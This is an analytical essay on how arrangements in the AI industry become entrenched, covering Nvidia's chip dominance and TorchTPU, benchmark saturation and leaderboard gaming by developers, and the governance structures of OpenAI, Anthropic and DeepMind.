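Nvidia held about 90 percent of the market for AI accelerators in August 2026, although its customers had good reason to leave. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) ("Nvidia's 'moat' under siege") puts the price of a top GPU at about $30,000 and Nvidia's margin at 75 percent, some 20 points above its nearest competitor's. About 150 companies are designing AI chips, and AMD, the second-largest GPU maker, more than doubled its data-center revenue in a year, to $6.7 billion a quarter.

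That percentage probably understates how far the largest companies have moved, because a share of chips sold leaves out chips that a company makes for its own use. Epoch AI found that at the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, thanks to the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) it designs. The figures are estimates because chip designers seldom disclose exact sales. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *TPUv7* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3, which they considered the two best models that November, relied mostly on TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips for both training and daily use. Google has also begun selling TPUs to outside customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*.

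The buyers in Arthur's model are all the same size, but buyers of AI chips are not. Rewriting software costs roughly the same whether it will run on 100 chips or 100,000. If a rival chip saves $3,000 apiece, a buyer of 100 saves $300,000, which might pay one good engineer for a year, while a buyer of 100,000 saves $300 million. The switching cost that deters a university laboratory or a bank is negligible for Anthropic. Even so, Huxiu reports that Google and Amazon depend heavily on Nvidia and spend most of their capital budgets on its products, but that they have to look for alternatives because they are building data centers faster than the supply of chips is growing.

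To reach smaller customers, Google has tried to make switching to its TPUs easier. It used to expect outside TPU users to learn JAX, the framework its own researchers favor. *Google reportedly launches TorchTPU project to boost TPU compatibility with PyTorch* (Chang and Hsiao) describes the move to support PyTorch as a challenge to CUDA's dominance. With TorchTPU, a developer should be able to run an existing PyTorch program by changing one setting to "tpu", according to the engineers who built it (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026, *TorchTPU*). PyTorch normally sends a chip one operation at a time, which wastes much of a TPU's capacity. TorchTPU gathers operations into larger blocks as they arrive, and this alone makes programs run 50 to more than 100 percent faster than when operations are sent singly. Google and Meta published the code on October 20, 2026 (Simpson, 2026, *Introducing TorchTPU*).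 Amazon opened a public test of similar software for Trainium at about the same time (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips*).

Getting a program to run is easier than getting it to run fast. Basile and colleagues warn that some models need redesigning to use a TPU fully. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* (2026) notes that *kernels*, the small routines that do the heavy arithmetic, remain specific to the TPU. Developers can keep kernels they wrote for Google's older software, but not those they wrote for CUDA. The code has been public for less than two months, too short a time to show whether smaller companies will move. For now, CUDA is entrenched among ordinary buyers, while the largest AI developers have found ways to avoid depending on it.

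PyTorch has gained from all this and was *entrenched* by December 2026. Google had a strong incentive to draw developers to its own rival frameworks, but it adapted its chips to PyTorch, much as typewriter makers adapted their machines to typists who knew QWERTY.

But PyTorch was itself a latecomer. Google released its TensorFlow framework in 2015, and it led the field for several years. By 2019, though, most papers at the leading conferences that mentioned a framework mentioned PyTorch. Both frameworks were free and ran on the same Nvidia chips. Researchers start new projects every few months and write much of their code afresh for each one, so TensorFlow's head start gave them little reason to stay with it. Companies with TensorFlow code in their products were slower to switch.

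### The hardware lottery

In the 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, then a computer scientist at Google, argued that a platform can also determine which ideas succeed. A research idea may win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the key methods by the end of the 1980s, but the computers of the time ran them badly, and the field largely turned to other approaches. GPUs, which happen to be good at multiplying large tables of numbers, revived neural networks around 2012. That year Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats, among other things, and within a year another team did comparable work on a few machines with GPUs.

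Hooker worried that chip makers would now specialize in the networks that had won, which would make it more expensive to try anything else. The TPU engineers describe a small example. Many models split their attention calculation, the step that relates words to one another, into pieces of size 64. Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used that size, and its researchers trained on Nvidia GPUs. Current TPUs work best with pieces of 128 or 256, so models that keep the 2017 size make these competing chips look slower than they are.

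The general claim is hard to test, because we can't know how a losing idea would have done on hardware that suited it better, and some ideas lose because they are bad. Neural networks are mixed evidence, since they did come back, but only after more than two decades. Even so, competition among chip makers would not necessarily give other kinds of model a better chance. TPUs devote their main cores to the same dense matrix arithmetic that GPUs do well, and some new chip companies are designing for particular types of model, so the transformer could become more entrenched even if CUDA lost its dominance.

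### How concentrated benchmarks are

Benchmarks become more useful as more researchers adopt them, because readers learn little from a score on a test that nobody else uses. Researchers therefore have a reason to choose the test used in earlier papers, even if another fits their question better.

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how unevenly papers used datasets from 2015 to 2020, based on records from Papers With Code, a catalog that researchers and Facebook maintained jointly. The main analysis covered 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets, grouped into 133 tasks such as face recognition. For each task, the study computed a Gini coefficient, a measure economists use for income inequality, which is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median across tasks was 0.60. With the study's correction for small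 samples, a task with four datasets has this value if one is used 70 times and the others 10 times each.

Dataset use had become more concentrated. With the size and age of each task held constant, a model predicted an increase in concentration of 0.113 over the five years. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Researchers also relied heavily on datasets made for other tasks, and only 7.5 percent of papers on image generation tested their systems on a dataset made for that purpose. Two of the main face recognition datasets stayed in heavy use until their makers retracted them, one because of serious ethical violations.

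The trend was weaker for language tasks, where even its direction depended on how Koch and colleagues set up the model. The data end in 2020, so they don't cover the tests that language model developers now report. A Gini coefficient measures how unevenly researchers use datasets, not which dataset they use most, so it can stay at 0.60 for years while the most-used dataset changes every year. The study therefore shows that researchers concentrate on the same datasets, but they may also move to new ones together.

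### Tests that wear out

They have moved on together several times.

| Test | Began | An early result | A later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest (recognizing objects in photos) | 2010 | 72% correct within five guesses | 98% in 2017, the last contest |
| GLUE (nine language tasks) | 2018 | About 70 | Above the human score of 87 in 2019 |
| SuperGLUE (harder language tasks) | 2019 | About 71 | Above the human score of 90 in January 2021 |
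| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 2020 | 44% | 86% in March 2023 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 2024 | 33% | 81% in November 2025 |

Benchmarks don't fit Arthur's assumption that the benefit of adopting a technology keeps growing as more people adopt it. A shared benchmark is very useful for comparing models while their scores are spread out, but of little use once every good model scores within a few points of the top. Switching is also easy, because a developer can report a new test alongside the old one for as long as it likes, whereas typists could not use two keyboard layouts at once.

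A heavily reused benchmark can stay useful for years. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built a new ImageNet test set from new photos, following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. A decade of reuse had therefore not ruined ImageNet as a way to rank models, though researchers no longer needed to compete for the top score.

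MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions, lasted longer as a headline number than GLUE did. For about four years, almost every language model developer reported MMLU scores. A 2024 check, *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that 6.5 percent of the questions contained errors, which makes a gap between 88 and 90 percent nearly meaningless. When Google launched Gemini 3 and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, neither company's main results table listed MMLU. Both listed a translated version to test how well the models work in other languages. MMLU is therefore *kept in form only*, because the questions are still used but companies no longer use them to show how capable a model is.

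SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real software project and a report of a fault in it. The model edits the code, and automated tests check whether the repair works. In 2024 OpenAI paid software developers to pick out 500 fair, clear problems, and this set, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Its staff had examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and the tests were faulty in 59.4 percent of them, often because they rejected repairs that worked. Because the projects are public, models could also encounter them in training, and OpenAI found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems and their solutions.

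These two flaws make each other worse. If about 82 of the 500 problems reject correct work, a model that hasn't memorized the answers might stall near 84 percent, and the easiest way to score higher is to recall the expected answer. Scores were close to this limit by the time OpenAI stopped using the test, so there was little room left for improvement without memorization. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and other companies have since built others.

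### Chatbot Arena

One leaderboard has avoided this fate, because it has no maximum score. On Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model then converts the votes into ratings, such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64 percent of the time. Better models simply push the ratings higher, so the test cannot fill up.

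*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may tune models to the kinds of question and style of answer that do well on the Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million Arena votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, and found that a few companies could enter many versions of a model in secret and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including a separate image leaderboard, while university laboratories had none.

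Ratings are based on a limited number of votes, so they are partly luck, and the highest of several ratings will on average be too high. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies received 1,069 and 1,052 points, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of another model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The margins of error on these scores were about 20 points or more, so a company that publishes only its higher score is partly publishing random error.

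The size of this gain in practice is less clear. The study reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Testing more versions cannot produce a smaller gain under the same assumptions, so the two figures must rest on different assumptions.

Companies can also train on the votes. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4 percent of the Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, compared with 29.7 percent for 83 open-weight models combined. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little improvement on other tasks. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The Arena's organizers disputed several of the figures and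 said any developer could submit as many versions as it liked.

The Llama 4 launch showed the problem in practice. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on the Arena for an unreleased version tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked around thirtieth. The organizers tightened their rules, and the Arena, by then a company, kept operating. Investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026. The Arena is entrenched in the sense that it has survived a serious challenge to its credibility.

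In 2015, ImageNet's organizers found that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to test its system about 200 times in six months, when the rules allowed two attempts a week. They barred the team for a year. In 2025, this kind of repeated testing was a service to large customers.

### Headline scores and who reports them

This history suggests the hypothesis that the field replaces each benchmark once it is no longer useful, but keeps looking for one headline number and letting developers grade their own models. There is good evidence for the claim about replacement, although leaked answers and faulty tests can make a benchmark useless before high scores do.

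Demand for a single number has also persisted, but outsiders now do most to meet it. Developers publish tables of a dozen or more results, and independent testers combine them into one score. Raschka's estimate that the best open model trails by 93 days is based on one combined index. OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting AI ability by a single metric, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but lawmakers have so far preferred to count the computation used in training.

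The clearest case is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *time horizon*, introduced in March 2025, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete a task, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a four-hour horizon and β equal to 1, a model succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks.

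Task length has no upper limit, but any set of tasks has a longest one. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, its success curve crosses 50 percent beyond the data and *h* becomes a guess. When METR began, *h* was about an hour. By November 2026 METR had moved to new, harder tasks but kept *h* as its measure, and public models reached up to 27 hours, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Each new set of tasks takes more work than the last, since someone has to spend days on a task before METR knows how long it takes a person, and models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR has tested on coding and optimization.

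Self-reported benchmark scores became the norm only around 2020. The organizers of ImageNet and GLUE kept the test answers private and scored every entry, but MMLU's answers were public, so developers could score their own models. In 2022, Stanford researchers tried to standardize evaluation with HELM, a project that ran 30 language models through the same tests under the same conditions. They found that developers had previously tested a typical model on only 18 percent of HELM's core scenarios. HELM raised the figure to 96 percent, but companies kept publishing their own numbers. Self-reporting has outlasted MMLU and SWE-bench Verified, and it spreads quickly to new benchmarks. The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 on October 27, 2026, and the next month Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 included a score of 49.1 percent on it, the best in Anthropic's own comparison.

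Companies keep grading their own AI models because they have access to them before anyone else does. A developer can publish its results on launch day, when journalists and customers are paying attention, while an outside tester has to wait for the release unless the company grants early access. Arthur's model does little to explain why self-grading persists.

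## Company charters and who must agree to change them

Companies could stop using the MMLU benchmark without asking anyone, but a company's charter is harder to change because corporate law and the charter itself require certain people to consent. How long a charter provision lasts depends on how many people can veto a change, how independently they decide, and what they would gain by agreeing.

A toy calculation shows how a rule's survival depends on the number of veto holders, their independence and their willingness to agree to a change. Suppose that someone proposes scrapping a rule once a year, and that all *n* veto holders must agree, each independently with probability *p*. A proposal then passes with probability *p*^*n*, and the rule lasts 1/*p*^*n* years on average. If *p* is one half, a rule with one veto holder lasts two years on average and a rule with three lasts eight. If the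 three always vote alike, because the same people sit on all three boards, the rule lasts only two years. If a large payment raises *p* to 0.9, a rule with three independent veto holders lasts only about 16 months.

The calculation leaves out people who have no formal vote but can make a veto too damaging to use, and such people decided the biggest fight in OpenAI's history.

### OpenAI's first two structures

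OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. It had no shareholders, and its directors owed their duty to its mission. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." OpenAI said it feared a race in the final stages of AGI development with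 no time for precautions. Nobody outside OpenAI had any say in whether a rival qualified.

By 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a company that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became extremely profitable, which was the case its founders cared about. The nonprofit's board kept control of the new company, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

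### Four days in November

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do so. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Investors also pressed for Altman's return.

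Four days after the firing, Altman was on his way back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, had led to the firing (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The episode is therefore poor evidence of how the board would have handled a dangerous model, but it does show how much power the employees had. No court or shareholder vote overruled the board. The employees could leave and take the company's value with them, which would have left the directors with little to control.

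### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors also weigh a stated public purpose, would run OpenAI. The nonprofit would own a minority stake and fund charitable work in fields such as health care and education. SoftBank, which agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment, could hold back $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

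Nearly everyone with a formal say in OpenAI's restructuring plan wanted it or could expect to profit from it. The nonprofit's board had proposed it, and investors and employees owned stakes that would be worth more without a cap on returns. The exceptions were the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. Delaware's Kathy Jennings had opened a review in October 2024, when the idea was first reported. A campaign of former employees, law professors and nonprofits petitioned California's Rob Bonta to step in.

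In May 2025 OpenAI gave way on control, announcing that the nonprofit would stay in charge of the new company. It still rejected the petition's legal arguments, later writing to Bonta's office that they "collapse under a fair account of the facts" (OpenAI, 2025).

Neither attorney general had a vote, but both could sue, and investors would hardly have put tens of billions of dollars into a company whose ownership was being contested in court. Both were independent of OpenAI and owned no shares in it, but their incentives were not purely about safety. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement that set the state's terms, opens with OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue, and its first numbered term keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California.

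OpenAI's restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell its main assets or give anyone else a vote on directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release even when the company's risk limits would allow the release.

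Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the campaign that had petitioned Bonta, sets the result beside the old structure and the abandoned plan:

| Feature | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the company | None | Appoints its directors and can veto on safety |
| Mission comes before profit | In every decision | No | In safety and security decisions only |
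| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Charter's promise to stop competing | Yes | Not mentioned | Published, but not legally binding |

The OpenAI Foundation's legal control of the company is *entrenched*. OpenAI's leaders and investors tried to end it, with billions of dollars at stake, and failed. But the control is narrower than it was, because the Foundation no longer manages the business and has lost the special right to govern AGI that OpenAI had once explicitly reserved for it.

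The Foundation's board can also undo this arrangement by giving up the special stock. It would have to notify California's attorney general 21 days before consenting to a change of control. That gives Bonta's office time to go to court, but no power to veto the change.

### The cap, the mission and the Charter

OpenAI has *reversed* the profit cap, and whether the public lost depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the investors' caps totaled *C* and the company eventually paid out *V*. Under the old rules, the nonprofit received about *V* − *C* once *V* exceeded *C*. Under the new ones, it receives about 0.26*V*, which is more than before if *V* is below 1.35 times *C* and less if *V* is above that. If the caps totaled $1 trillion and OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old rules and would receive $1.3 trillion under the new ones. OpenAI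 has not disclosed the caps, so outsiders can't calculate the payout above which the nonprofit does worse.

The sum leaves out the old 2 percent stake and the Foundation's right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The Foundation's 26 percent was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, which puts the whole company at about $500 billion. A tenfold rise would take it to $5 trillion, or growth of about 17 percent a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the right to more shares gives the Foundation, which is responsible for caution, a reason to prefer speed.

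OpenAI has dropped safety from the description of its mission that most people see, but not from the mission that the attorneys general can enforce. In its tax return for 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The return for 2024 has only that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and OpenAI (2026) describes the mission the same way in its public policy agenda. This shorter wording is close to that of the 2018 Charter. The agreement with California fixes the mission as it stands in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Delaware's account of that mission still includes the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. The attorneys general can enforce the certificate, together with the rule on safety decisions.

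The Charter is less well protected. Both attorneys general made it a condition that the new company adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. Not For Private Gain interpreted this as a renewed commitment to stop competing in the circumstances the Charter describes. It also pointed out that the commitment would bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't.

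Six months later OpenAI published a new set of principles, which do not mention stepping aside for a rival, as Euronews (2026) noticed. OpenAI's policy agenda names these principles, not the Charter's, as the guide to its work. In *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, OpenAI says competition "drives progress." In the same statement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose shared limits on how far AI may outstrip people. These limits are another answer to the fear behind the 2018 promise, but they would bind every company, whereas the promise was that OpenAI would stand down alone. OpenAI has never announced that a rival meets the Charter's test, though it now competes with at least one company, Anthropic, that former employees founded over safety. The Charter is therefore *kept in form only*.

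### One board or two?

Since the restructuring, the argument has been about who sits on the boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review that critics published a year after the deal, found that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine can outvote the other two on anything, including whether to give up the Foundation's control. In the toy calculation, the company's consent and the Foundation's consent therefore count as nearly a single veto.

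Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory," since there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. November 2023 is a weak counterexample, because the quarrel was about trust and the board lost. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, was milder, telling Stokel-Walker that the settlement is much better than the original plan but that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" when the same people serve on both boards.

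The two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board, and Christiano is a non-voting observer on that board. California's agreement called for at least one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. OpenAI met the deadline about six weeks early by adding a new director, so no sitting director had to leave the company's board. The critics accept that this satisfied the agreement but call it the bare minimum.

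Defenders of letting directors sit on both boards can point to the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters, and to the yearly training that these directors must take on their separate duties. They can also argue that directors who know the business may be better able to stop it. The 2023 board was fairly independent of management, and part of its trouble was that it could not win the company's support. The argument is plausible, but no one can know whether it is right until the Foundation stops something. Ordinarily, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model, after an internal group has advised him.

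Shareholders have less power. They can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26 percent against a removal, about 90 percent of the remaining votes would be needed to pass it, and the Foundation would then choose the replacements.

### Musk's lawsuit and the clock

A court could still have undone all of these changes. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity and enriching themselves. He wanted Altman off the board and damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not control the company.

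After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the nine jurors took two hours on May 18, 2026, to find that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, so the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had been free to do what they did.

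Laws set deadlines for lawsuits because memories fade and because people come to rely on arrangements that nobody has challenged. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, and Brockman testified that his own stake was worth about $30 billion. The time limit generally starts when the person suing knew, or should have known, of the wrong, which favors anyone who changes an institution gradually. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company openly in 2019, when it looked like a modest way to pay for computers. As in Collingridge's dilemma, a donor who objected then would have had a weak case, while one who waited until the stakes were obvious risked missing the deadline.

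The last step, the 2025 restructuring, was recent enough to challenge in court, but the two attorneys general best placed to sue had just agreed not to object. Their agreement is conditional. California's depends on OpenAI having given Bonta's office accurate information, and it reserves the attorney general's other rights. Musk can no longer undo the capped-profit company of 2019 unless an appeal succeeds, but the attorneys general could still challenge the present structure.

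### The Microsoft contract

OpenAI's deal with Microsoft once contained another protection for the nonprofit's mission. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI licensed it only "pre-AGI technologies." If OpenAI had achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have lapsed, and the nonprofit could have decided what to do with AGI without interference from its largest investor.

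Only Microsoft and OpenAI had to agree to change their contract, and both had strong incentives to trade. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the arrival of AGI was verified, whichever came first. According to Not For Private Gain, the deal also ended the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's license. What remained of the AGI clause appeared to end on April 27, 2026, after further bargaining. That day, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced the clause's history through years of OpenAI's web pages.

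Both exclusivity and the AGI clause count as *reversed*, and both changed with very little conflict. The clause was meant to benefit humanity, but humanity was not a party to the contract, and the clause does not appear in California's conditions.

### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They made it a public benefit corporation from the start, which is a weak protection by itself. As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, Delaware law permits the directors of such a company to balance profit against its public purpose, but it does not tell them how. The purpose can also be changed. Willison (2026) found that later versions of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation replaced the 2021 wording, "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity," with humanity's long-term benefit.

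*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes Anthropic's main innovation as adding a trust that helps choose the board. The trust owns one share, called Class T, which pays nothing and does not expire. This share lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The founders helped choose the first group, which included Christiano, now at the OpenAI Foundation.

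On paper the trust controls the board by four votes to three, but it has had all four of its directors in place only from April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, until May, when Jay Kreps resigned. Kreps's seat was still empty on October 7, when the pseudonymous author loops (2026) described the board in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. With three directors on each side, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks most ties. The trustees could have filled the seat at any time, so the vacancy reflects their priorities more than the board's design.

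Anthropic changed the balance again when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its filing for the sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a new Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders hold about 240 million ordinary shares each, but together they own only roughly a tenth of the company.

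Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the share behaves under strain:

- New stock cannot dilute it, so the public's shares together never hold more than 49.9 percent of the vote.
- If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, it follows the split among public shareholders.
- It disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the company that holds it for 90 days.

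Outside shareholders therefore cannot dismantle the trust against the founders' wishes, but it is less clear who can. Before the flotation, Anthropic's certificate allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of other shareholders agreed. However, Anthropic had described "failsafe" provisions under which a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* drew attention to these provisions, and loops inferred that they must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

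The flotation also gave votes to employees other than the founders. Their Class E shares have no economic value and carry a vote only on certain limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them in advance as tie-breakers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that the founders can overrule the trust only with the employees' support. He expects the trust to end up running the company if enough founders leave.

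The employees are a second veto holder and the one to watch, though they are not very independent. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had no vote but still reversed the board's decision to remove the chief executive. Anthropic has given its staff a formal role in the same kind of dispute. They may care more about the company's mission than outside investors do, but many of them own stock, work for the founders and would lose money if the trust held back a profitable model.

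The trust also has a narrow remit. Its trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), and Anthropic can amend its Responsible Scaling Policy without a shareholder vote. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he could find no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The four sitting trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

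The trust is untested. The serious test would be its directors opposing Amodei on an expensive decision, and there is no public record of that. The trust kept its power through the flotation, and investors bought the shares even though Anthropic had warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. That is mild evidence in its favor, since a founder seeking the highest price might have dropped it. But the founders wanted to keep it, and nobody else could have removed it.

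### DeepMind asked too late

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, had similar worries before either company did. When Google bought it in 2014, the founders obtained a promise of an ethics board, whose members Google never publicly named. For several years afterward, they negotiated for a separate legal structure with something like a nonprofit's independence, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google refused, and the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had told staff the month before that the talks were over.

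Google could refuse on its own, and it had a clear incentive to do so because it had bought DeepMind and was covering its losses, which came to £477 million in 2019 alone. The founders could resign, but they could not take the laboratory's computers or models with them, and the structure included no charity for an attorney general to defend.

DeepMind's founders had much the same idea as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but the order of events differed. OpenAI's founders wrote a nonprofit into the structure before there was anything worth fighting over, so ten years later the people who wanted to remove it needed consent. DeepMind's founders sold the company before they had such a structure in place, so they were the ones who needed consent. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Demis Hassabis, who had led DeepMind through the talks, in charge of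 the combined unit.

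## Voluntary commitments that a company can withdraw alone

A company that makes a voluntary commitment can drop it without anyone's consent. In the toy calculation for charters, this is the case where the only veto holder is also the one asking for the change. Only the consequences of breaking the commitment, such as resignations, lost customers or bad press, protect it. A simple game shows how severe those consequences must be to protect a promise to slow down.

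### The pause game

Two companies are building similar AI models, and each must decide whether to pause until its safeguards catch up. The table gives the payoffs for one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Continue | 4 | 1 |

Each company gets one more point by continuing than by pausing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and get 1 point each, though both would prefer the 3 points each they would get by pausing together. A lone promise to pause is unstable because the company that made it gains a point by breaking it. The company will keep its promise only if the trust it would lose is worth more than that point.

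Now suppose the payoff from continuing alone is only 2, perhaps because customers or regulators punish it. Each company then does best by matching the other. If *q* is the chance that the rival pauses, the average payoff is 3*q* from pausing and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from continuing. Pausing is better when *q* is above one half, so matching promises hold once each company can verify that the other is keeping its word.

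Verification helps even with the original payoffs if the game repeats. Suppose both companies pause in every round until one catches the other cheating, after which both continue permanently. If cheating is detected after one round, a company gains nothing by it as long as the chance of each further round is at least a third. If detection takes two rounds, that chance has to be at least 58 percent. A company that expects one big lead to decide the race has little reason to count on further rounds.

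Outsiders are not yet good at this kind of checking. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute.

### Military work

In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used Google's software to analyze drone footage. In June, Google said it would let the contract lapse and published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

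Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. In the post that introduced the new principles, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Newspapers reported the removal the same day. That July, the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

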